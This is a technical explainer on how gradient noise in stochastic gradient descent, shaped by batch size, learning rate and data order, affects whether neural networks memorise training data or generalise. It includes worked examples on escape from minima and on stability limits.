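# Gradient noise and memorising solutions: how batch size, learning rate and data order affect generalisation

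## What are memorising solutions, and where does gradient noise come from?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all large networks learn by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which saves computation by calculating each change to the parameters from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set. Each batch gives a slightly wrong direction for the change, and this error is called gradient noise. Many researchers think the noise is useful because small batches and large steps may steer a network towards parameters that work on new data and away from parameters that merely reproduce the training examples. Others dispute this, and Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct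 Regimes of Deep Learning*, found that the noise can help or harm depending on how the network trains.

### Why many solutions fit the same data

A network has a list of parameters θ and is trained on N examples. Each example has a loss, a number that is small when the network's output is close to the right answer, and the training loss L(θ) is the average over all N examples. The gradient of L is the vector of its slopes, one per parameter. If we picture L as a landscape with one horizontal dimension per parameter, the gradient points uphill. Full-batch gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This descent is noiseless, and the basin of a solution is the region from which it leads to that solution.

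A model can fit its training data perfectly without learning the rule behind it. For example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. If the true rule is "twice the first input", the parameters (2, 0) are a generalising solution because they express that rule. The parameters (0, 2) are a memorising solution because they fit the training example without capturing the rule. They give 0 for the new input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 2.

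Large networks have the same freedom in far more dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with n parameters, one output and d training examples, where n is larger than d. Each example imposes one equation on the parameters and so removes one dimension. The parameter settings that satisfy every equation, and so give zero training loss, form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, though the data may first need a tiny change. The proof requires a smooth activation function, and it guarantees that the surface is not empty only if the last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have a 950,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

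The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the landscape curves around such a point. On Cooper's surface it has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros, so the loss rises in d directions and is flat, to second order, in the others. Sharpness measures the Hessian's size. For example, in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) used the Hessian's trace in their theory and its largest eigenvalue in their experiments.

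Sharpness and memorisation are different things, though. The model abx, trained to output 1 for the input 1, has zero squared loss both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both settings give the same predictions on all inputs, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second.

### Networks can fit random labels

Real networks can memorise a large dataset, so a good fit to the training data does not imply a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced all the training labels with random ones, and trained standard image networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78%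 on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. For Inception on CIFAR-10, it was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, although the architecture, optimiser and number of parameters were the same. The size of the network therefore cannot explain the small gap with true labels. Explicit regularisers, which are added to training to discourage overfitting, do not explain it either. Test accuracy with true labels was 85.75% without weight decay (a pull on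 the parameters towards zero) or random image cropping, and adding both raised it only to 89.05%.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised varying fractions of the labels. The networks fitted every training label whatever the fraction, but their test error rose steadily as it increased. One set of parameters can therefore hold both a useful rule for most images and memorised answers for the rest. Memorising and generalising are two ends of a range, and a trained network often lies between them.

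Ten years later the puzzle remains, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe it as a problem of breaking ties. Many models fit the training data perfectly but disagree on unseen cases, so the learning algorithm has to select one. Implicit regularisation is a preference among models that comes from the algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues could identify this preference exactly, since SGD converges to the solution with the smallest norm. In the two-parameter example, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at that solution, (1, 1), which wrongly predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). Sterkenburg and colleagues note that no known theorem connects such a preference among individual models to good generalisation. A tie-breaking rule helps when it suits the data, and whether gradient noise provides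 a suitable one is largely a question for experiments.

### The noise in a batch gradient

SGD replaces the full gradient with the average over a batch of B examples. Its update is

θ ← θ − η g_B(θ), where g_B(θ) = (1/B) × the sum of gᵢ(θ) over the batch.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate. One pass over the data is an epoch, and it takes N/B updates. Gradient noise is the difference g_B − g, where g is the gradient on the whole training set. It averages to zero over all the batches one could draw, and its spread has an exact formula. For a batch that contains no example twice (sampling without replacement),

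Cov(g_B) = (1/B − 1/N) K, with K = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ.

K is the sample covariance matrix of the individual gradients, with a row and a column for each parameter. In *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) prove the formula by counting how often each example, and each pair of examples, appears in a batch. Their proof does not assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

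If a model has one parameter and four training examples with gradients −3, −1, 1 and 7, the full gradient is their mean, 1. The deviations from it are −4, −2, 0 and 6, and their squares add up to 56, so K = 56/3 ≈ 18.67. With B = 1 the noise variance is (1 − 1/4) × 18.67 = 14. With B = 2 it is (1/2 − 1/4) × 18.67 ≈ 4.67. The six possible pairs have means −2, −1, 2, 0, 3 and 4, and the average squared distance of these from 1 is 28/6 ≈ 4.67, which matches. With B = 4 every batch is the whole dataset, so the variance is 0. If SGD instead drew each example independently, allowing repeats within a batch, the variances would be 14, 7 and 3.5, so a batch of four would still be noisy.

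The formula shows that the noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients. If every example had the same gradient, K would be zero and a batch of one would give the same gradient as the full set. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, describe each update as an ordinary downhill step on a loss surface that changes with the batch, rather than as a random push from outside. The noise also varies with the parameters. With a squared loss, each gᵢ is proportional to the network's error on example i, so when the network fits every example perfectly, all the gradients are zero and so is the noise.

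### Batch size, learning rate and data order

A larger batch reduces the noise in each gradient. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman point out that the spread of the noise shrinks by the same factor in every direction of parameter space, so the directions in which the examples' gradients differ most remain the noisiest.

The learning rate scales both the average step and its noise. In the four-example case with B = 2, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an average step of −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and doubling the rate doubles both. Their relative size within a single step stays the same, but a smaller learning rate reduces the noise over a longer stretch because it takes more steps to cover the same distance, and independent errors partly cancel over those extra steps. The accumulated variance over a fixed distance of descent is then roughly proportional to η/B, the noise-to-step ratio,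 which acts as a temperature in the simplest theories. A large learning rate can also make a step overshoot the bottom of a narrow valley, even without noise.

Data order determines how the noise in one step relates to the noise in the next. Suppose training shuffles the four examples and splits them into two batches. If the first batch holds −3 and −1, its mean is −2 and its noise is −3. The second batch must then hold 1 and 7, with mean 4 and noise +3. These errors cancel as long as the parameters barely move between the two steps. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) showed in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, with M = N/B batches per epoch, the noise in any two steps of the same epoch has a correlation of −1/(M − 1). The correlation is −1 for two batches and about −0.002 for 500, but the small correlations still add up to full cancellation over the epoch. The noise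 in independently drawn batches does not cancel this way, although a single batch of distinct examples is equally noisy under either scheme.

### Repeated data and single passes

All of this assumes a fixed training set that the network visits repeatedly. In single-pass training, the network sees each example about once, and the noise is naturally measured against the gradient over the whole data distribution rather than over a finite sample. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that the 1/N correction then drops out, and the noise covariance is the covariance of the individual gradients divided by B.

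The two settings also differ in whether there are memorising solutions to escape. A network can lower its loss by storing answers when the data repeats, but not when each batch is fresh, because the loss just before each update is then measured on unseen examples. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained image and language models both ways and found that small-batch noise improved the final result only when the data repeated, so evidence from one setting does not carry over to the other.

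Most language-model pretraining has assumed a single pass over a very large body of text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, argues that the limited supply of good text increasingly forces repetition, which makes the older work on training for many epochs relevant again. Min also notes that real datasets contain natural duplicates and passages that developers repeat on purpose, so even a nominal single pass can show a network the same text many times.

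### Four meanings of "escape"

Researchers often write that noise helps a network "escape" bad solutions. The word covers four different processes, and they run at very different speeds.

In the oldest picture, a ridge of higher loss separates two valleys. Without noise, gradient descent would stay in the first valley, and a network gets out only when a run of noisy steps happens to carry it over the ridge. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) gives the mean time for SGD to pass from one valley to the next through the lowest point of the ridge. In *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021), the number of steps grows exponentially with the height of the barrier multiplied by B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. If that exponent is 5, the exponential factor is about 150; doubling the batch size raises the exponent to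 10 and the factor to about 22,000. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of barrier crossing to explain grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

A network can also leave a solution because the updates themselves push it away. Near a minimum with curvature h in one direction, a full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows at every step, without any lucky sequence of batches. Batch noise can have the same effect at minima where full-batch descent would be stable. According to *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022), the time to leave then depends only logarithmically on the height of the barrier, and in its experiments ten steps were enough to reach a high-loss region.

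Drifting is much gentler, because noise can move the parameters sideways along a connected surface of perfect or near-perfect fits, such as the one Cooper described, while the training loss hardly changes. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes two phases for very small learning rates. SGD takes about 1/η steps to reach the surface, then diffuses slowly along it for about 1/η² steps. With η = 0.01, these phases take 100 and 10,000 steps, up to constants. The training loss would stay almost flat during the second phase, even if the test error fell.

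Finally, a network may never enter the memorising basin. Vyas and colleagues call this kind of divergence a "fork in the road", where noisy and noiseless training start from the same point and end in different regions. This is prevention rather than escape, so evidence for it is of little use in judging whether noise could free a network that had already settled into memorisation. Barrier crossing and drift are the natural candidates for escape. Instability can cause both prevention and escape, because a network can neither settle into an unstable solution nor remain in one.

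None of the four processes inherently favours generalisation. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives an example from modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as on a clock). When the amount of training data was close to the minimum needed to learn the rule, a small learning rate tended to keep the network in the generalising basin, while a large one moved it to a memorising solution.

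## How could noise push a network over a barrier between two solutions?

The usual theory of barrier crossing comes from physics, where a particle stays in an energy well until random collisions with surrounding molecules push it over the barrier. When the theory is applied to SGD, the training loss corresponds to the particle's energy and gradient noise to the collisions. The analogy relies on several approximations, some of which fail when a network has memorised its data.

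### From single steps to a continuous path

Jastrzębski and colleagues begin by splitting the SGD update into the full gradient and the noise:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η g(θₖ) + (η/√B) εₖ.

Here εₖ is a random vector with mean zero and covariance C, the covariance of the gradients on single examples. The batch must be much smaller than the training set, so that the 1/N correction is negligible, but large enough for the average to be roughly Gaussian.

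Suppose SGD takes m steps, few enough that g and C hardly change. The average displacement is −mηg. The errors in different steps are independent, so their variances add up to mη²C/B. Now measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by η, so that m steps last Δt = mη. The average displacement becomes −gΔt and the variance becomes (η/B)CΔt. The learning rate has dropped out of the first expression and survives in the second only as η/B. In the limit of small steps, the path follows a stochastic differential equation:

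dθ = −g(θ) dt + √(η/B) R(θ) dW, with RRᵀ = C,

where dW is a Gaussian random increment with variance dt in every direction.

Two runs with the same η/B therefore approximate the same random process. If we multiply both η and B by five, each step covers five times as much training time and uses five times as many examples, so the runs should match epoch by epoch. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an image network called VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001 and B = 128, and again with η = 0.005 and B = 640. The learning curves were very similar. A higher η/B was also associated with flatter minima and better validation accuracy, including in runs with partly random labels.

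### Which valley does noise prefer in the long run?

The equation has a simple long-run solution if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions, and the same everywhere. Then C = σ²I, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient in each direction. Imagine a huge number of independent runs with one parameter each, and let P(θ) be the density of runs at θ. The gradient carries runs downhill, a flow of −L′P. The noise spreads them from crowded regions to empty ones, a flow of −DP′ with D = ησ²/(2B). (The 2 appears because a diffusion constant D produces a variance of 2Dt after time t.) At equilibrium the flows cancel, so P′/P = −L′/D, and therefore

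P(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/D) = exp(−2BL(θ)/(ησ²)).

The same formula holds with many parameters. Physicists call it the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution, and D plays the part of the temperature T.

A direct check supports the exponent −2BL/(ησ²) over the one Jastrzębski and colleagues print, −BL/(2ησ²), which is four times smaller. In a valley with L = hθ²/2, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ²/B. For small η, the variance of θ settles at ησ²/(2Bh), which is the variance of a density proportional to exp(−2BL/(ησ²)).

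The share of runs in a valley is roughly proportional to its volume multiplied by exp(−L/T), where L is the loss at the bottom. For a bowl-shaped valley, the volume is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so flat valleys are large. Suppose a flat valley has ten times the volume of a sharp one, but its loss is 0.01 higher. If ησ²/B = 0.1, then T = 0.05, and the higher loss reduces the flat valley's share relative to the sharp one's by a factor of exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The flat valley then has about 8 times as many runs as the sharp one. If ησ²/B = 0.002, then T = 0.001, the factor is exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045, and the sharp valley has about 2,200 times as many runs as the flat one. The two have equal shares when ησ²/B is about 0.0087.

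This calculation has limited bearing on memorisation, because memorising and generalising solutions can both have zero training loss. With no difference in loss, the exponential factor is 1 at every temperature, so the odds at equilibrium would be 10 to 1 in favour of the flat valley whatever the batch size. Batch size and learning rate would affect only how fast the runs approached equilibrium, which could take far longer than any real training. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the assumptions behind their equilibrium result too restrictive for it to apply directly to practical training.

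### How long does a crossing take?

The time to cross a barrier follows the Kramers–Arrhenius law, which chemists and physicists developed for reactions and diffusing particles:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T.

Here τ is the mean escape time and ΔE is the height of the barrier above the bottom of the valley. In one dimension, τ₀ = 2π/√(hₐ|h_b|), where hₐ is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and h_b is the curvature at the top of the barrier. For SGD with isotropic noise, ΔE/T = 2BΔL/(ησ²).

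For example, with a loss barrier of 0.01, η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and curvatures of size 1, τ₀ is about 6.3 units of training time, or 63 steps.

| Batch size B | B/η | ΔE/T | Mean escape time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | 3.2 | about 1,500 |
| 32 | 320 | 6.4 | about 38,000 |
| 64 | 640 | 12.8 | about 23 million |
| 128 | 1,280 | 25.6 | about 8 trillion |

With 50,000 training examples, the second row is about 24 epochs and the third about 29,000. A crossing that is routine at one batch size would practically never happen at twice that size. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the batch size, and it also doubles the number of steps in each unit of training time.

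The formula is exact only when the temperature is far below the barrier (*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, 2026), so the first row is a rough estimate. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* reports a close fit to the straight-line relation between ln τ and 1/T in deep linear networks.

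### Gradient noise depends on direction

Real gradient noise is far from isotropic. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) examines how the direction of the noise affects escape from a minimum. If training starts at a minimum, the expected loss rises by approximately (t/2) Tr(HΣ) over a short time t, where H is the Hessian and Σ is the noise covariance, including the factor of η. The trace is large when the noise points in the directions where the loss curves most.

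In a valley with 100 directions, one with curvature 100 and the rest flat, isotropic noise with a total variance of 1 puts 0.01 into each direction, so Tr(HΣ) = 1. If all of that variance goes into the steep direction instead, Tr(HΣ) = 100 and the loss initially rises a hundred times faster.

SGD noise resembles the second case. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* reports a correlation as high as 0.999 between the entries of the noise covariance and those of H/B, in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The two match because the examples' gradients differ most in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive, and near a minimum those are also the directions of high curvature.

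Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on a small image network with 11,330 parameters. The training set contained 1,000 clothing images with correct labels and 200 with random ones. They first trained the network with full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until it fitted all 1,200 labels, then continued with different kinds of noise. Ordinary SGD with B = 20 and artificial noise aligned with the Hessian both moved the network to a flatter solution with better test accuracy. With isotropic noise, the network stayed trapped, whether the noise had the same total size or a strength tuned for the best result.

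The result shows that SGD can improve a network that has already fitted random labels. But we cannot tell from accuracy and sharpness what shape the path had, so the network may not have crossed a barrier. The updates might have been unstable in the sharp valley, or the parameters might have drifted out along a low-loss route. Later in the same SGD run, Tr(HΣ) was about ten million times smaller than at the start, so another escape was extremely unlikely.

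Alignment with the Hessian also changes the escape law. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, the mean escape time is

τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/hₐ + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature hₐ of the valley now appears in the exponent. With isotropic noise in one dimension, making a valley four times as sharp only halves the escape time. In the new formula, with the values from the table, s = 1/2 and a ridge curvature of −1, the same change cuts the time by a factor of 11 at B = 32 and about 120 at B = 64. SGD should therefore leave sharp valleys much sooner than flat ones of the same depth.

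To test this, the researchers simulated 100 escapes per setting, using two-layer networks ten units wide on four small datasets. The logarithm of the escape rate changed linearly with B and with 1/η, as the formula predicts. The escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps, so the test covers slow crossings in tiny networks rather than large-scale training.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the noise. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), Simsekli and colleagues found evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise in 2019, which would make single large jumps the main way out of a valley. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* repeated the measurement and found heavy tails only when it pooled values across parameters. Across batches, the noise looked Gaussian for batch sizes above 16.

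### Gradient noise shrinks with the loss

For memorisation, the most important departure from the physical picture is that the noise fades as the network fits its data. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked this out for the squared loss. Each example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output, so the noise covariance is an average of squared errors multiplied by outer products of output gradients. Near a minimum, the Hessian is roughly the average of those outer products without the errors. If the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient, the average splits into two factors:

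Cov(g_B) ≈ (2L/B) H.

The noise follows the Hessian, as before, but its variance is also proportional to the training loss. Mori and colleagues measured this proportionality in the later part of training, in both a fully connected network and a convolutional one. It also held approximately for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

They then rescaled time so that the clock runs faster when the loss is high. This turns the fading noise into constant noise on a different landscape, log L. The barrier that counts is then the ratio of the loss at the ridge, L_s, to the loss at the minimum, L_m, and the mean escape time is proportional to

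(L_s/L_m)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where h is the curvature of the valley in the escape direction and n is the number of directions in which the valley curves appreciably.

With B = 10, η = 0.1, h = 10 and n = 2, the exponent is 10. If the loss is 0.01 at the minimum and 0.02 at the ridge, the factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the loss is 0.0001 at the minimum and 0.0101 at the ridge, the barrier has the same height but the factor is 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. If the loss at the minimum is exactly zero, there is no noise there, so the network never escapes. The exponential law with fixed noise would give the same finite escape time in all three cases.

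The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this result as a power law in the learning rate, but in the formula the power law is in the loss ratio, and the learning rate η appears in the exponent. Doubling B/η still squares the main factor, so the result remains extremely sensitive to batch size and learning rate.

Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network of ten hidden units that sorted 10,000 digits into odd and even. They trained it until the loss settled near 0.035, then varied the batch size and learning rate and timed how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. The times followed the predicted power law over 100 runs. They took the curvature from the measured Hessian, but chose n = 9 because it gave the best match, although the estimate from the Hessian was about 10. They used passing a threshold as a stand-in for crossing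 a ridge, because it is hard to tell when a real network has crossed one.

A network that has memorised every training example therefore seems unlikely to cross a barrier late in training. Some noise would remain if the network still made errors on some examples, or if there were a source of noise other than the batches.

### When is η/B not enough?

The continuous equation assumes small steps and small batches, and Jastrzębski and colleagues showed its limits experimentally. When they multiplied η and B by the same factor, the learning curves matched up to a point and then separated. The mismatch was worse with a smaller training set.

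Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, explained this with a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and takes the sign of the result. The correct class depended on only one input direction. The loss reached zero once the perceptron classified every example correctly by a margin κ. They found three regimes of stochastic gradient descent.

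With small batches and a sufficiently large η/B, noise makes the weights on the irrelevant inputs grow to a size proportional to η/B. The weight on the relevant input must then grow to compensate, reaching about (η/B)N^γ, where γ is larger for harder tasks. In this regime, η and B matter only through their ratio.

If η/B falls below a level proportional to the margin κ, the noise no longer affects the outcome and SGD behaves like full-batch gradient descent.

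The ratio η/B also stops determining the final weights when the batch is too large. Keeping η/B fixed while raising B means raising η, and the first step changes the relevant weight by about η. Once B exceeds roughly N^γ, this first step is larger than the weight that noisy training would have reached, and the final weights then depend on η alone.

The same three regimes appeared in deep networks. For a fully connected network that separated odd from even digits, the batch size at which the ratio stopped working grew roughly as N^0.2, where N is the size of the training set, so a training set 16 times as large would raise it by a factor of only 1.7. With a larger margin, the growth was closer to N^0.4, a factor of 3 for the same increase in data.

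More noise did not always improve accuracy. In one perceptron experiment, the lowest test error came from full-batch training with a very large learning rate, which fitted nearly all the data in a single step. A comparison of batch sizes at fixed η/B can therefore mix the effect of noise with that of a large first step.

### When does SGD change valleys?

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for moves from one valley of the loss landscape to another during training. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images, with batch sizes from 10 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1. They ran each setting 20 times from the same starting parameters. Runs with a batch size of 1,000 used the whole training set at every step, so they had no gradient noise.

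The researchers copied the network at chosen moments in an SGD run and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy descended to the bottom of the valley it was in. The researchers then compared the endpoints of copies from different moments to tell whether SGD had changed valleys in between. They compared the test images each endpoint misclassified rather than the weights, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function if their units are in a different order.

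Copies of the network from early in training reached different endpoints from later copies, so SGD had moved the network between valleys. Later copies ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, until a point Yang and colleagues call freezing, after which all the endpoints were similar. In their January 2026 version, they marked freezing by a training loss below 0.1, by which time jumps between valleys had almost stopped. Freezing times based on endpoint similarity correlated strongly with those based on training loss. In most settings, the network had settled in its final valley by the time it reached perfect training accuracy.

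The freezing time, measured as steps multiplied by η, rose with the noise level, η/B. Noisier runs also ended further apart from each other and in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

This seems to conflict with the equilibrium theory, which predicts that more noise weakens the preference for flatter valleys when the noise follows the Hessian. Yang and colleagues explained the discrepancy with a model of two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the ridge between them rises until crossings stop. At any fixed stage, stronger noise does weaken the preference for the flatter valley. But it also lets crossings continue until a later stage, when the preference is stronger, and this second effect is larger. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, the model's approximate formula implies that quadrupling the noise doubles the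 odds of ending in the flatter one.

The experiment supports the idea that noise steers a network towards a solution early in training much more than the idea that noise helps it escape one later. Noise changed the outcome while the loss was still falling, but could hardly move the network between valleys once the fit was close. A network that had already memorised its data would normally be past that point.

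Even the evidence that noise steers the network early in training has limits. The researchers found barriers on the straight lines between final solutions, but a curved route could avoid them. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* cites earlier work that found almost flat paths between minima, though it argues that SGD hardly moves along them because the noise vanishes in flat directions. The experiment shows that noise affected which valley the network ended up in, but test accuracy varied only weakly across the settings, and part of the increase in flatness came from a rescaling of weights between layers that leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

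## Why can some solutions not hold a network trained with large steps or small batches?

Ordinary updates can carry a network out of an unstable solution, whereas crossing a barrier requires an unlikely sequence of batches. A solution is linearly stable if small displacements from it do not grow under these updates. The term "linearly" refers to approximating the gradient near the solution as a linear function of the displacement.

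### The limit on full-batch steps

A full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the network's displacement from a minimum with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the network can stay near the minimum only if η is at most 2/λ. With η = 0.1, it can stay near minima with curvature up to 20. At curvature 25, the factor is −1.5, and a displacement of 0.00001 grows to a distance of 1 in about 28 steps. Doubling the width of the region around the minimum adds fewer than two steps to the escape. With many parameters, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

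Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, compared this limit with the sharpness of the solutions that full-batch gradient descent finds. They trained a network on 1,000 clothing images until the loss was below 0.0001. The final sharpness averaged 19.6 at η = 0.1 and 3.9 at η = 0.5, just under the limits of 20 and 4. At η = 0.01 it averaged 53.5, far below the limit of 200. So a small step allows sharp solutions, but training doesn't always reach the sharpest one allowed.

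### Examples that disagree about the curvature

Small batches add a further requirement. Suppose two training examples have losses a₁θ²/2 and a₂θ²/2, so θ = 0 fits both perfectly. The curvatures a₁ and a₂ might be 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Their mean is 1 in both cases, so each full-batch step with learning rate η = 1.5 multiplies θ by −0.5, and the network settles at θ = 0.

SGD with B = 1 picks one of the examples at random for each step. With curvatures 1 and 1, both examples multiply θ by 1 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the squared distance falls to a quarter of its value at every step. With curvatures 0 and 2, the flat example leaves θ unchanged and the curved one multiplies it by 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −2. The squared distance either stays the same or quadruples, so its mean grows by a factor of 2.5 per step, or about 9,500 over ten steps. SGD leaves this second solution, even though it is no sharper than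 the first, because the curvature differs between its examples.

A perfect fit, such as θ = 0, can be unstable even though the gradient noise there is zero. Any displacement from θ = 0 brings back noise in proportion to its size, and the growth factor of 2.5 is the same however small the displacement is. In the theory of fading noise from the previous section, by contrast, a network at a perfect fit would never escape.

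For one parameter and N examples, Wu, Ma and E derived the exact condition for the mean squared distance not to grow:

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1.

Here a is the mean of the examples' curvatures and s is their standard deviation, which the researchers call non-uniformity. The first term is the square of the average factor, and the second is the variance of the factor between batches. With curvatures 0 and 2, a and s are both 1, and the sum is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

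Neither term can exceed 1, so a must be at most 2/η and, when the batch is much smaller than the dataset, s must be at most about √B/η. A larger learning rate lowers both limits, while a smaller batch lowers only the limit on s. In the networks that Wu, Ma and E trained, s was roughly proportional to a, which may explain why small batches also led to flatter solutions.

They then tested the limits on a network that had memorised wrong labels. They trained it using full-batch descent with η = 0.1 to fit 1,000 correctly labelled clothing images and 200 with random labels. The solution had a sharpness of 19.9, a non-uniformity of 51.7 and a test accuracy of 71.44%. They continued training from this solution in four ways.

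| Continued training | Relevant limit | Did it leave? | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 100 | s up to about 100 | No | 70.90% |
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 4 | s up to about 20 | Yes | 72.42% |
| Full batch, η = 0.3 | a up to 6.7 | Yes | 72.69% |
| Full batch, η = 0.5 | a up to 4 | Yes | 72.52% |

The limits correctly predicted which runs would leave the sharp solution, and those runs left within a few steps, so instability is a good explanation for the similar escape that Zhu and colleagues observed. However, accuracy improved by only about one percentage point, and full-batch descent with a larger step improved it as much as small batches did, so the benefit did not depend on gradient noise. All the runs ended with a training error below 0.0001, so the networks that left the sharp solution still fitted the random labels.

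The mean squared distance is only one measure of stability. With η = 1 and curvatures 0.5 and 2.5, the factors are 0.5 and −1.5. The mean squared distance grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75. A typical run therefore converges, while a few runs with many large factors raise the average. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) requires a negative long-run growth rate, which tests whether the typical run converges. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) extends the analysis to higher powers of the distance, which give more weight to rare large excursions.

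### A sharpness limit of √B/η

Non-uniformity is expensive to compute, and the theory does not tie it to sharpness. *The alignment property of SGD noise* removes it by using the noise's alignment with the Hessian and its proportionality to the loss. If a solution with zero training loss is linearly stable, then

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀).

The left side is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The constant μ₀ is a lower bound on how well the noise aligns with the Hessian. The alignment is 1 when the noise covariance for a single example is exactly 2LH, the approximation that Mori and colleagues used.

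After an SGD step, the expected loss is at least η²Tr(HC)/(2B), the part that comes from the noise, where C is the single-example noise covariance. Alignment makes this noise term at least η²μ₀‖H‖_F²/B times the current loss. If that multiplier is greater than 1, the expected loss grows at every step.

We can check the bound on the two-example problem. With curvatures 0 and 2, the alignment and ‖H‖_F are both 1, so the bound requires η ≤ 1 for B = 1, the same threshold as the exact condition. If both curvatures are 1, the examples' gradients are identical, so the noise and the alignment are both zero and the theorem gives no limit.

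The result assumes a squared loss, a perfect fit to the training data, and a network close enough to the solution for the linear approximation to hold. The alignment must also stay above μ₀. The researchers proved that it does for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, and measured the alignment in nonlinear networks. In a convolutional network, it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. The bound is a necessary condition for stability, so a solution that satisfies it can still be unstable.

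This limit depends on B and η differently from the noise-to-step ratio. With μ₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 16, a stable solution can have a Frobenius norm of at most 40. Multiplying both η and B by four keeps η/B the same but halves the limit to 20. With B = 64, a learning rate of 0.2 keeps the limit at 40. A solution can therefore be stable in one run and unstable in another with the same η/B, even though the diffusion theory treats the two runs as the same random process.

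The SGD limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm also does not grow with the size of the network. Full-batch stability limits each eigenvalue to 2/η, so with a million parameters the Frobenius norm could be as large as 2,000/η. With B = 16 and μ₀ = 1, the SGD limit is 4/η. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives another size-independent limit, of 2/η on the Hessian's trace for batches of one example.

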